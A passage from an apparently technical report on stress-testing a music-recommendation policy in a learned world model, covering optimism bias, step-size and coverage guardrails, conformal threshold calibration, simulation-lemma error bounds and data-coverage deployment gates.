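$$p_W(\hat v \mid o, a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v \mid o, a)$$

Here $o$ is the opening picture. Suppose 95% of recordings with similar opening pictures succeeded, so the picture alone puts the odds of success at 19 to 1. If the command then multiplies the odds of failure by five, the model still gives success a probability of 19/24, or about 79%.

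Comparing the DreamDojo models gives this explanation some support. Training the smaller one further on GR-1 recordings raised normal task completion from 14% to 92%, but also raised bias from 51.3% to 76.9%. The larger model's bias was 87.2% with or without that training, perhaps because it had little room to rise. The smaller model had much less bias than the larger one, so using a larger model didn't fix the problem. Adding failures to the training data and checking whether the bias falls would test the explanation directly. Yang and colleagues recommend such data but didn't try it.

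The same cause might explain some of the missed boundaries in *WorldFailBench*, where the researchers fine-tuned every world model on expert data. It can't explain the book example, where the models predicted only failure.

### Ordinary inputs that break a world model

The altered actions in MiraBench are deliberate faults. Shi and colleagues show that a world model can also fail on inputs that seem ordinary.

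In one case, a simulated agent moves through two connected rooms. Changing only its starting position, to another permitted one, raised the world model's average error in predicting its position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The researchers used a separate network to read positions from the model's internal state, but that network's own error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, far too little to account for the change. Another world model's forecast missed the moment when an agent passed through an opening in a wall.

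When the researchers reran some of the worst starting points for the block-pushing task with 16 new random seeds, the average error score was 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the default starting point. The weakness was therefore repeatable but modest in this test.

Forecast errors like these can make a policy look safer or more dangerous than it is. A music team can list the held-out sessions with the largest prediction errors and check whether they share a feature, such as a late hour or a missing rating. If they do, the team should distrust both simulated passes and simulated failures for similar histories.

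### Does the music model respond to the music?

LUCID's logs meet some of the conditions for optimism bias. Listeners gave 16,927 positive ratings and 2,561 negative ones, so 87% were positive. About two in five sessions also have no mood report at the end. If people who feel worse are less likely to fill one in, the world model was trained on too few bad outcomes. No one has tested AMRS for this bias. The robot results make it a reasonable worry, but choosing songs is too different from controlling a robot gripper for the error rates to carry over.

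The recommender's equivalent of ignoring the action would be to predict the same mood whatever song plays. Chan and colleagues have one result that bears on this. They trained and tested a version of the world model that never saw the recommended song:

| Signal | Measure | With the recommended song | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | R² | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Rating | AUC | 74.1% | 73.4% |
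| Valence | R² | 42.6% | 40.0% |
| Arousal | R² | 37.9% | 37.9% |

All four differences are within the noise. But songs make a large difference in the rollouts, where the gaps between Random's and Greedy's predicted valence and arousal are more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of the moods listeners reported.

The two results can both be true, because the version without the song was a separate model trained without it. Its accuracy shows that the song isn't needed to predict the logged moods, but the deployed model may still react strongly to songs. Chan and colleagues don't investigate the gap, so what follows is inference from the published figures.

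The song may matter even though the logs don't show it. The production policy chose songs by fixed rules, using listeners' preferences and mood tags, so the history may be enough to predict roughly what kind of song comes next. The mood report also covers a whole session, and withholding the recommended song probably removes only the last of six or seven. Removing the earlier songs instead didn't hurt accuracy either, but each test left the other songs in place, and those could have compensated for the missing ones. Testing a version with no songs would be more informative.

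A song may also predict a listener's mood without causing it. For example, bedtime may be the reason people both hear slow piano music and report low arousal. The model could learn to associate the two, and if a policy then played the same piece to someone at noon, the model would predict a calming effect that the piece might not have. More data from the same production policy wouldn't fix this. Fixing it would take sessions in which similar listeners heard different songs for reasons unrelated to their mood.

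The rollouts may also magnify small effects, because each predicted mood goes back into the history and the model relies heavily on past feedback. If each song lowers predicted arousal by 0.05 and the model carries the whole drop forward, predicted arousal is 0.25 lower after five songs and 0.15 lower on average across those songs. Developers could check for this by comparing predictions after only the first song, before the effect has built up.

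The last possibility is extrapolation. Most pairings of a random song with a random history never occurred in the logs, so training did not keep the model's predictions for them realistic. The fallback towards the average that Chan and colleagues describe would fit the ratings but not the moods. Random's predicted rating is 0.876, and 87% of real ratings were positive.

A rough calculation suggests that the Random result is harder to explain than the Greedy one. If songs' effects on arousal followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, they would account for only about 4% of the variation in listeners' reports, which the test without the song could miss. The best of 6,988 songs would still raise arousal by about 0.19 more than the average song. Greedy's predicted arousal is only 0.117 above Copycat's, so song effects this small would be enough to produce the gap.

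Random draws from the whole catalogue, so its songs should have an average effect, yet its predicted arousal is 0.262 below Copycat's. The song effect is so small that Copycat's typical song would have to be more than five standard deviations better than the average song to explain the gap, which isn't believable. Some of the difference probably comes from magnification or extrapolation.

To separate these two causes, developers could use the world model to predict arousal for every song in the catalogue after one history, then compare songs that the production policy often played after similar histories with songs it never did. If predicted arousal drops sharply only for the unfamiliar songs, extrapolation is the likely cause. In a stress test, a predicted swing after a familiar song is a reason to examine the policy more closely, while a swing that appears only with unfamiliar songs may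 reflect the world model more than the policy.

The same distinction matters for training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator can be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising one, if the policy can exploit it. AMRS's DPO policy learned from the world model's scores for candidate replacement songs, and half of those candidates were drawn at random from the whole catalogue. Some of its training pairs may therefore have depended on predictions where the model has the least data.

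## How does a finding become a step-size limit or a coverage floor?

Suppose a stress test finds that some listeners in calm mode start at an arousal of 0.30 and reach 0.80 five songs later. Developers could retrain the policy, but the new version might fail somewhere else. A guardrail prevents the failure whatever the policy prefers. Getting from a finding to a working rule takes six steps:

1. Confirm the failure by repeating it with similar histories and, if possible, in a second world model.
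2. Name the quantity to limit. Here it could be the rise in arousal since the session began.
3. Choose a threshold, such as 0.20.
4. Choose where to enforce the rule, either during training or in the app just before a song plays.
5. Define a fallback for when no song satisfies the rule.
6. Rerun the stress test with the rule in place.

The last step is easy to get wrong. If the rule limits the world model's predicted arousal and developers use the same model for the rerun, they will find no violations outside the fallback, even if all the predictions are wrong, because the rule has already removed every song the model predicts would exceed the limit. To test the limit, they have to score the rerun with a different world model or a measure the rule doesn't use.

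A rerun in the same model can still reveal side effects, such as lower predicted valence, lower coverage or a fallback that plays in half of all sessions. The rerun should include histories that never failed, because blocking one song changes the policy's input for every later choice.

### Penalties, shields and safety layers

The mildest way to enforce a limit is to penalise large steps during training. If $\Delta\hat a$ is the predicted change in arousal, $\delta$ the largest acceptable change and $\kappa$ the weight of the penalty, the utility becomes

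$$U' = U - \kappa\,\max(0,\ |\Delta\hat a| - \delta)$$

With $\kappa$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.1, a song that moves arousal by 0.2 loses 0.05. If its utility was 0.06 higher than the next song's, training still favours it. Developers can raise $\kappa$, but *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) points out that developers care about the risk but can set only the weight, so they have to learn by trial and error which weight produces which risk. The KL penalty in AMRS has the same drawback.

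A *shield* enforces the rule while the system runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place it either before the policy, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after the policy, where it replaces an action only if that action breaks the rule. Either way, the shield should interfere as little as possible. It also has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. This requires a model of the environment, which can be rough as long as it errs on the side of caution.

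Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced the *safety layer*, which makes the smallest correction that satisfies a limit. They had systems such as data-centre cooling in mind. From logged data, a network learns how much each action changes a safety signal $c$, such as temperature, in one step. If $u$ is the action, $\mu$ the action the policy proposed, $g$ the learned sensitivity and $C$ the limit, the layer solves

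$$\min_u \tfrac12\|u-\mu\|^2 \ \text{ subject to }\ c + g^\top u \le C, \qquad u^* = \mu - \left[\frac{g^\top\mu + c - C}{g^\top g}\right]^+ g$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the temperature is 24°, the limit is 25°, each unit of action adds 0.5° and the policy proposes 4 units. The result would be 26°, so the layer reduces the action to 2 units. The formula assumes that an acceptable action exists, that no more than one limit applies at a time, and that an action's effects appear quickly.

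A recommender has to choose among whole songs. Dalal and colleagues consider this case simpler, because a system can remove the unsafe options from the list. With a guardrail, AMRS's policy would search only the allowed songs, instead of the whole catalogue, for the closest match to its target sound. For songs, this is the equivalent of the smallest correction, and it needs no retraining.

Recent work favors separating the component that enforces a limit from the one that makes predictions. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends that a world model inform a safety filter, which then accepts, changes or rejects the action under its own assumptions. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) combines a learned ranking of actions with a separate shield and a series of fallbacks. Separation matters because a filter that shares the planner's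 inputs or internal state can repeat the planner's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of world-model safety. An arousal filter built on AMRS's world model would have this weakness, because the policy learned from the same predictions.

### A limit for each song and for the session

Let $a_t$ be the listener's arousal before the next song and $\hat a(h_t, x)$ the predicted arousal after song $x$. The step-size limit allows the songs

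$$A_\delta(h_t) = \{x : |\hat a(h_t,x) - a_t| \le \delta\}$$

and the app plays

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\arg\max_{x \in A_\delta(h_t)} s(h_t,x) & \text{if any song is allowed}\\ \text{the fallback} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the policy's own score. Suppose arousal is 0.40, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the policy's top choices are a march with a predicted arousal of 0.58 and a pop song with 0.49. The filter removes the march and the app plays the pop song.

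With $\delta$ at 0.1, the filter would still allow the steady climb from 0.30 to 0.80 in five songs, because no step exceeds 0.1. Stopping it takes a session limit:

$$|\hat a(h_t,x) - a_0| \le \Delta$$

With $\Delta$ at 0.2, arousal can't pass 0.50. It could still fall to 0.10 and then rise to 0.50, so developers who care about the largest swing should cap that directly. Each new session also resets $a_0$, so three sessions in one afternoon could each add 0.2. A limit over several hours would catch this.

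Extreme starting moods cause a different problem. If the world model predicts that arousal will fall from 0.95 to 0.75 whichever song plays, a step-size limit of 0.1 blocks the whole catalogue for a listener it was meant to protect. Limiting only increases in arousal would avoid this. Developers could also compare each song's prediction with the median prediction for all songs after the same history, which removes the change common to all songs.

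The limits can also leave a session with no allowed songs. This happens when a listener has reached 0.50 and the model predicts that every remaining song will add a little more. A shield that checks two or three songs ahead would avoid choices that lead to this.

### Knowing that a session is risky is easier than choosing a safe song

A filter needs the world model to compare songs for the same listener at the same moment. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested whether learned models can make this kind of comparison for simulated robot arms. At each decision, the robot's policy proposed 16 movements. A filter checked the policy's first choice and, if it looked unsafe, switched to the movement with the fewest predicted violations or to a simple fallback such as lifting the arm.

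The filter worked well when it made its predictions with an exact copy of the simulator. On one set of tasks, the share of episodes without a safety violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. Learned models were much worse at choosing between movements. The best one scored 0.864 at separating dangerous situations from safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing, but a model that wasn't given the proposed movement scored the same. At ranking the movements available in a single situation, the learned models that were given the movement scored only 0.551 to 0.560. Bolla cautions that the training data contained few situations with both safe and unsafe options.

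AMRS shows a similar pattern. Its world model predicted arousal equally well with and without the recommended song, so it may be able to predict which listeners are likely to end a session agitated without being able to identify which song would help. Its typical arousal error of 0.19 is also nearly twice a limit of 0.1, although any part of the error that stays constant during a session would cancel when the filter subtracts one prediction from another.

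Missing inputs make filters fail too. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a real robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, which can't measure temperature, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it never failed. In another task, more than half of the movements that caused a spill came just after the camera-only model had rated a spill unlikely. The missing mid-session reports in LUCID's logs are a comparable gap.

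### Limiting tempo or loudness instead

Developers can limit properties they can measure in the recording instead of relying on predicted arousal. For example, a rule could forbid a song more than 3 decibels louder or 10 beats per minute faster than the last one. Both values are available before the song plays and are the same for new and regular listeners. A person can also check the rule by hand.

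Limiting changes in tempo and loudness doesn't directly limit changes in arousal. A slow, quiet song can upset a listener if it reminds them of a funeral, while a fast song they love might do no harm. Step limits on measured features also need a cap on the total change per session, since five increases of 10 beats per minute raise the tempo from 60 to 110.

For listeners who can't report distress, it seems best to make the measured limit the hard rule and use predicted arousal only to tighten it. An error in the world model could then make the app too cautious but couldn't let through a sudden jump in volume. For wellness users who can skip songs, it may be worth giving predicted arousal more weight, because it can adapt to the person.

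### When no song passes

In one of Bolla's benchmarks, none of 64 proposed movements was safe in 43% of the decisions where the robot's first choice was unsafe, so even a perfect filter would have needed a fallback. With the exact simulator, trying only the fallbacks came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate on one benchmark and 3.5 on another. If that carries over to music, developers might do better using the world model to detect a risky session and then switching to a fixed list of songs, rather than using it to find the safest song.

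Filtering can also empty a recommender's list. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters that keep items above a minimum score. If the one video a user will object to has the highest score, raising the minimum removes all the harmless videos first, so the list is safe only once it is empty.

The researchers therefore fill the gaps with videos the user has seen before and didn't flag as unwanted. In tests on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, this kept recommendations more useful than simply removing videos. But when the researchers reused any unflagged video, the rate of unwanted videos exceeded the permitted limit, because some users flag a video only on the second viewing. Reusing only videos that the user had watched for some time on the first viewing solved this.

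That check would not work for listeners who can't skip songs, because every song plays to the end. Instead, a music therapist or family member could approve a short list for each person. If those songs also break the limit, the app could lower the volume gradually and alert a carer. Stopping the music suddenly is also a change and needs testing like any other action.

Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluations report what the system does when no option qualifies, because an apparent improvement can depend on frequent safe stops. An evaluation of a music policy would therefore report how many songs came from the fallback. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, which tests shields in driving simulations, warns that a shield can create unjustified confidence in an unvalidated policy.

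### A coverage floor applies to many choices at once

An app can check a step-size limit before each song, but it can only check a coverage floor over a period or a number of recommendations. For AMRS's 6,988 songs, a floor of 5% means 350 different songs. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) discusses fairness to users and content creators, and distinguishes between enforcing a requirement at every recommendation and enforcing it over time. It favors enforcement over time because a strict rule at every step can reduce engagement sharply.

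Developers can meet a floor in several ways. With a quota, they choose the songs that need more plays and reserve places for them. A re-ranker keeps the policy's scores but adds a bonus for songs that are behind their target:

$$s'(h,x) = s(h,x) + \eta\,\max(0,\ q_x - c_x)$$

Here $c_x$ is the number of plays song $x$ has had, $q_x$ is the number it should have had by now, and $\eta$ sets how much the shortfall matters. A song with a small shortfall is played only to listeners it already suits. *FARE* (2026), which personalises financial content, describes an earlier system that uses this kind of correction. Random exploration is simpler still, because the app replaces a fixed share of the policy's choices with songs drawn from the whole catalogue.

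### What a 5% floor would cost

Chan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the cost of random exploration. Their test of 2,350 recommendations gave DPO a coverage of 2.2%, or about 154 songs. To reach 5% with random picks alone, the number of picks $k$ must satisfy

$$1-e^{-k/6988} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = -6988\,\ln 0.95 \approx 358$$

That is about 15% of the recommendations. The Random policy's predicted valence is 0.202 and DPO's is 0.499, so replacing 15% of DPO's choices with random ones lowers the average by about 0.15 × 0.297, or 0.045, which is more than DPO's whole gain over Copycat (0.019).

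The estimate is less severe if DPO's own songs count towards the floor. The table compares the options.

| Way to reach 5% coverage in 2,350 recommendations | Recommendations replaced | Loss of predicted valence |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks alone | 358 (15%) | 0.045 |
| Random picks added to DPO's 154 songs | about 203 (9%) | 0.026 |
| One play each for 196 new songs that average 0.05 below DPO's valence | 196 (8%) | 0.004 |

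The last row uses an invented gap of 0.05 to show how a quota or re-ranker could lower recommendation quality less than random picks do. It needs almost as many replacements, because random draws from such a large catalogue rarely repeat. Any advantage therefore depends on developers finding songs that suit the listener nearly as well as the policy's favourites.

The length of the period matters even more. Reaching 5% takes about 358 random picks whether the app makes 2,350 recommendations or 57,822, the number in LUCID's logs. Over the longer period, those picks would be only 0.6% of recommendations and would cause a loss of about 0.002. A floor without a stated number of recommendations could therefore cause a large loss or almost none.

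These estimates are only as reliable as the world model's predictions for random songs, which looked suspiciously low. The calculation also treats each replacement separately, although an unsuitable song could affect the rest of a session. And a policy can meet the coverage floor by playing each extra song just once. Adding 203 random picks to DPO would more than double its coverage but raise its effective number of songs only from 69 to about 100. Developers who want songs to be played regularly should also set a floor for the effective number.

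### Live results for variety

Shopping and video platforms have tested similar methods on real users. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adding unfamiliar content to the video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. In the one that added random items from categories a user hadn't seen recently, the number of newly discovered categories rose by 0.12% and total video views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant.

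They then tried items that the ranking model had scored highly for that user in the past 30 days but had never been shown. Discovered categories rose by 3.47%, a measure of the variety of content shown rose by 8.47%, and completed views rose by 2.62%, all statistically significant. The system has run for more than six months and adds less than 1% to response time. Using only one day of past scores gave no significant gain, probably because too few good candidates build up in a day.

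A Google team reports a related result in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025). Their short-video service already showed new videos to some users to learn who liked them. The team added a filter that withholds a new video from a user whose predicted satisfaction is far below the video's average. The service then used 20% fewer impressions for exploration, while the pool of videos it could recommend grew by 10%. An ordinary A/B test divides only the users between test groups, so the team had to divide the videos as well to measure the pool.

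Exploration can also adapt as evidence arrives. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) lets developers set the probability that a new item beats an established one when the new item first appears, and the system then updates it from responses. In a live test on a service that chooses thumbnails for millions of users, the method increased successful plays and reduced impressions that the service counted as regretted.

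All three results favour selective exploration over random picks. They depend on scores that identify suitable unfamiliar items. AMRS may not have such scores, given its odd predictions for random songs. None of the three tests limited changes in mood, so the evidence for step-size limits still comes mainly from robotics.

### When the two rules conflict

The step-size limit removes songs that differ too much from the listener's current state, while the coverage floor pushes the policy towards songs it normally avoids. If only 250 songs, or 3.6% of the catalogue, ever pass the limit for listeners in sleep mode, the policy cannot meet a 5% floor for this group. *FARE* notes the same difficulty in ranking systems, where no re-ranker can meet an exposure target if an earlier stage supplies too few eligible items.

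A re-ranker can make the conflict worse over time. If the limit blocks a loud march every night, the march falls further behind its target and its bonus keeps growing. When the march does pass the limit for someone, perhaps because of a small prediction error, the bonus may rank it above every suitable song.

The step-size limit should take priority over the coverage floor, since a missed coverage target harms no one in a single session. The app can apply the limits first and re-rank only the songs that remain. Developers should cap the bonus and calculate coverage as a share of the songs allowed for each group. In sleep mode, where 250 songs are allowed, a 40% floor would require 100 different songs. If a catalogue-wide target relies on wellness users for the remaining coverage, someone also has to check that they aren't receiving all the experiments.

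The limits can also conflict with the purpose of a session. A session limit of 0.2 in both directions would stop an agitated listener from going from 0.80 down to 0.30 at bedtime. In sleep mode, developers could strictly limit rises and allow a gradual fall.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest starting point is to set the session limit at a quantile. Developers could use the 99th percentile of the rises in LUCID's 5,319 sessions with mood reports before and after. About 53 of those sessions would exceed it. This limit would keep new sessions within the range of most old ones, though it doesn't show that the old ones were harmless. Developers can't set a step-size limit this way because the logs have no mood reports between songs.

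Developers can use a trade-off curve to choose the limit $\delta$. They run the policy with several values and plot the share of harmful sessions against predicted valence and fallback use. If tightening the limit from 0.15 to 0.10 prevents many failures with little loss of valence or increase in fallback use, while going to 0.05 mostly triggers the fallback, 0.10 is a reasonable choice. They should then test that value on histories they didn't use to choose it, since the value that looks best on the curve often does so partly by chance.

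*Conformal risk control* replaces the judgement by eye with a formula. *CORA* (2026) uses it to decide when an agent may act on a phone without asking. In the musical version, each of $n$ past cases has a predicted change $d_i$ and a label $\ell_i$, which is 1 if harm followed. With $\rho$ as the highest acceptable rate of harm, developers choose the largest limit that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}[d_i \le \delta]\right) \le \rho$$

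With 999 cases and a $\rho$ of 2%, the limit can let through at most 19 harmful cases, because (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 2%. The 1 added to the harmful cases allows for the next case, whose outcome is unknown. If that case comes from the same population as the past ones, the chance that the rule lets through a harmful song is at most 2% on average. Sessions from one person resemble each other, so it is safer to count each person as one case. AMRS's test sets have about 94 people. Even if none came to harm, the fraction would be 1/95, or 1.05%, so no limit could meet a target of 1%.

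A guarantee about average risk can leave one group at much greater risk. If 900 wellness users have a 1% rate of harm and 100 listeners with dementia have 11%, the overall rate is 2%. Marcondes e Resende and Graziadei (2026), in *ReCIRC*, find that a single threshold often protects easy cases too much and hard ones too little. Their method adjusts the threshold to each case's estimated risk, and it had the lowest average risk for the worst-off group in all eight test settings. A music service could also set a separate limit for listeners with dementia if it had enough data.

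The formula assumes that loosening a limit never reduces harm. That holds for separate decisions but may fail for a whole session, because a tighter limit changes the later songs and may trigger an unsuitable fallback. *Learn then Test* doesn't need this assumption. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes it as treating calibration as multiple testing. Developers first suppose that each candidate limit is too risky, and accept it only if the data make that unlikely.

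Suppose they try five limits and want at most a 5% chance of approving any bad one, so they allow a 1% chance of error on each. Each limit gets 500 independent sessions. If the true rate of harm were 2%, three or fewer harmful sessions would occur just under 1% of the time. A limit therefore passes only with three or fewer, an observed rate of at most 0.6%, which is so far below 2% because there are so few sessions.

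### A guarantee from a simulator covers only the simulator

Simulated sessions are easy to run, so developers could run 50,000 and calculate a much more precise limit. But the guarantee would apply only to simulated listeners. If real listeners react differently, the calculation doesn't bound how often they are harmed.

Error margins calibrated on simulated images can be much less reliable on real ones. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained models on computer-generated pictures to estimate a spacecraft's orientation, then used more of these pictures to calculate error margins that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. The margins met that target on new generated pictures, but on photographs of a physical model of the spacecraft they contained the true rotation only 21–38% of the time under soft light and 9–15% under a harsh lamp. *Domain-Aware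 Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) calls this kind of failure silent, because the margins still look plausible and nothing in the output reveals the problem.

Some methods allow for a limited difference between the calibration data and the data seen in use. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) found a larger difference in its case studies than such a method permits, even for data that was supposed to resemble the calibration set. A music team would have to measure the difference on real listeners before relying on one of these methods.

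Prinster and colleagues avoid the simulator by calibrating on real data from a policy already known to be safe. They limit how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the safe one does:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{deployed}}(x\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(x\mid h)} \le \beta$$

If the safe policy plays a song 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 3, the deployed policy can play it at most 3% of the time. The researchers reweight outcomes from the safe policy to find the largest $\beta$ that keeps risk at or below the chosen level. In one experiment, on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work.

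This would suit a service that wants to move away from its production policy in measured steps. LUCID would need the probability with which its production policy chose each song, and that policy would have to give new choices at least a small chance. It would also need reliable records of harm, which are hardest to collect from the listeners the limit is meant to protect.

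## What can such a test miss, and what must still be tested in the world?

Even with guardrails, a policy can pass every test in a world model and still harm people. The world model may be wrong in the very situations that the policy creates, or it may have no way to represent the harm. More simulated sessions can't fix either problem, so some evidence has to come from real listeners.

### How small errors add up over a session

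A world model that is nearly right about each response can be badly wrong about a whole session, because errors carry forward through a rollout. The *simulation lemma* puts an upper bound on how wrong it can be. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002.

Suppose each song earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong response. If 70% of listeners with a certain history would like a song and the model predicts 65%, the error there is 0.05. Over $H$ songs, the predicted total reward $\hat V$ can then differ from the true total $V$ by at most

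$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \varepsilon(H-1)+\varepsilon(H-2)+\cdots+0 \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

A wrong response to the first song can affect the $H-1$ rewards that follow, a wrong response to the second can affect $H-2$, and so on. So the maximum error is $10\varepsilon$ for five songs and $1{,}225\varepsilon$ for 50. If the rewards are also off by up to $\varepsilon_R$ per song, the maximum rises by $\varepsilon_R H$. This extra term applies to AMRS, where the reward is a predicted mood.

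The simple formula is too pessimistic for long sessions because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr's version avoids this. When the rewards are exact, it gives a maximum of $H-\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)/\varepsilon$.

| Error per response | Songs | Highest possible reward | Maximum error, simple formula | Maximum error, tighter formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
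| 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 50 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 61.3 | 31.5 |

Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches the tighter maximum. In the music example, this would be a listener who stays content throughout, while the model predicts a small chance after each song that they will become permanently unhappy. The reverse error, lasting distress that the model doesn't predict, would be just as large and more dangerous. No formula can give a lower maximum without further assumptions, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that improvements must come from how developers train the simulator.

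Actual errors will often be well below the maximum. Some cancel out, and a listener who dislikes one song may recover during the next. Five-song sessions also leave little time for errors to build up.

In a stress test, the chance that a session fails matters more than its total reward. Lobel and Parr's argument also applies to this chance if the "state" is the whole history. After $H$ songs, the real and simulated histories still share at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$ of their probability. With an error of 0.05 and five songs, they share at least 77%, so the real and simulated failure rates can differ by up to 23 percentage points. A policy that never fails in the simulator could therefore fail in up to 23% of real sessions.

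The lemma can't give AMRS a useful error margin. AMRS's world model predicts a single value for arousal, while real listeners with the same history would report a range of values. Under the lemma's definition, almost all of the model's probability is in the wrong place, so the formula allows nearly any result.

### The model has to be right where the new policy goes

The lemma requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for every history the new policy might produce, and accuracy on logged data doesn't guarantee that. Suppose an old policy plays gentle songs 95% of the time and marches 5% of the time. The world model's error is 0.02 for gentle songs and 0.40 for marches, which averages 0.039 in the logs. If a new policy plays marches half the time, the same world model's average error becomes 0.21, and the maximum five-song error rises from 0.39 to 2.1 out of a possible 5.

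*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the situations the policy visits inside the model. This is less demanding than using the maximum error over all situations, but developers still can't calculate it, because no real listener has been in most of the situations the policy visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version, which adds the model's error on logged data to a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data.

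That second term is the best argument for AMRS's KL penalty. But the penalty keeps the policy close to Copycat, which only loosely imitates the production policy for new users, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the data.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates two errors that a developer could measure. *Response error* occurs when the simulator mispredicts how people in a given state react. *State-displacement error* occurs when the simulated people have drifted into different states from the real ones. For example, by the fifth song the simulated listener may be calm while the real one is agitated, so even a perfect prediction of how a calm listener reacts would not help.

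The accuracy figures that Chan and colleagues report are for predictions from real histories, so they reflect only the first kind of error, and only for the old policy's choices. To measure the second kind, developers could start from a real history, have the world model predict every response to the logged songs in the next session, and compare its final mood prediction with the reported mood. If that prediction is much less accurate than one made from the real responses, drift is a serious problem even within one session.

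### Checking data coverage before release

Data coverage can be expressed as the ratio of how often the new policy reaches a situation to how often the logs contain it. If the new policy reaches some combination of history and song 20% of the time and the logs contain it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results in which the amount of data needed for a guarantee grows with this kind of coefficient. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Huang and colleagues) describes error guarantees that depend on a coverage parameter when a policy is evaluated with linear models. If the logs never contain a situation that the new policy reaches, the ratio is infinite, and Steier explains that no method can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions.

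A world model relies on assumptions when it generalises. AMRS represents songs by their sound, so it can apply what it learned from one quiet piano piece to another that nobody has played. This addresses the coverage problem well if similar-sounding songs affect people similarly. Developers can check that assumption only with responses to songs the old policy did not usually play.

Steier turns coverage into a *deployment gate*, a check that a policy must pass before release. The first step is to estimate a weight $w_i$ for each logged record, which is high if the new policy would produce that situation more often than the old one did. The *effective sample size* is then

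$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 of 10,000 records have a weight of 90 and the rest have weights of about 0.1, the effective sample size is only 123. The gate also limits the largest weights and the *leverage scores*, which approach 1 when an estimate depends almost entirely on one record. In Steier's example, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid for 30 steps.

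| Check | Needed to pass | 5,000 episodes of random movement | After 200 targeted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest effective sample size at any step | at least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| 99th percentile of weights | at most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| 95th percentile of leverage scores | at most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The policy first fails the gate, then passes after the agent collects data near the situations it was missing. The survey introduces no new data or code, so this example illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence that the thresholds work. Steier calls the thresholds practical defaults and recommends stricter ones when the stakes are higher.

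LUCID would have trouble with this gate for two reasons. First, the weights come from comparing the logs with rollouts of the new policy in a learned model. If that model is wrong about which situations the policy leads to, the gate will check coverage of the wrong ones. Second, the 200 extra episodes in the example came from running the rejected policy for real, with some random actions added, and LUCID can't do that with vulnerable listeners.

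### Rare harms need far more data

Logs with enough data to improve the average outcome may still have too little to certify a limit on a rare harm. *Coverage Cliffs in Learning from Logged World Feedback* shows that when the logs lack relevant data near the worst outcomes, the limit a developer can certify can jump upwards or become useless.

Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, calculate how much data such a certificate needs. Suppose at most a share $u$ of outcomes may exceed some limit, and the true share for a safe policy is lower by a margin $\gamma$. If no weight exceeds $W$, the developers choose among $K$ policies, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of wrongly approving an unsafe one, the number of records needed grows like

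$$n \;\propto\; \frac{W\,u\,\log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

If the margin is always half of $u$, allowing 1% of bad outcomes takes five times as much data as allowing 5%.

The test used records of 36,481 prompts answered by five language models. A policy decides which model gets each prompt, subject to a limit on cost. The table shows how many records it took to certify a useful policy 90% of the time, with 32 policies to choose from.

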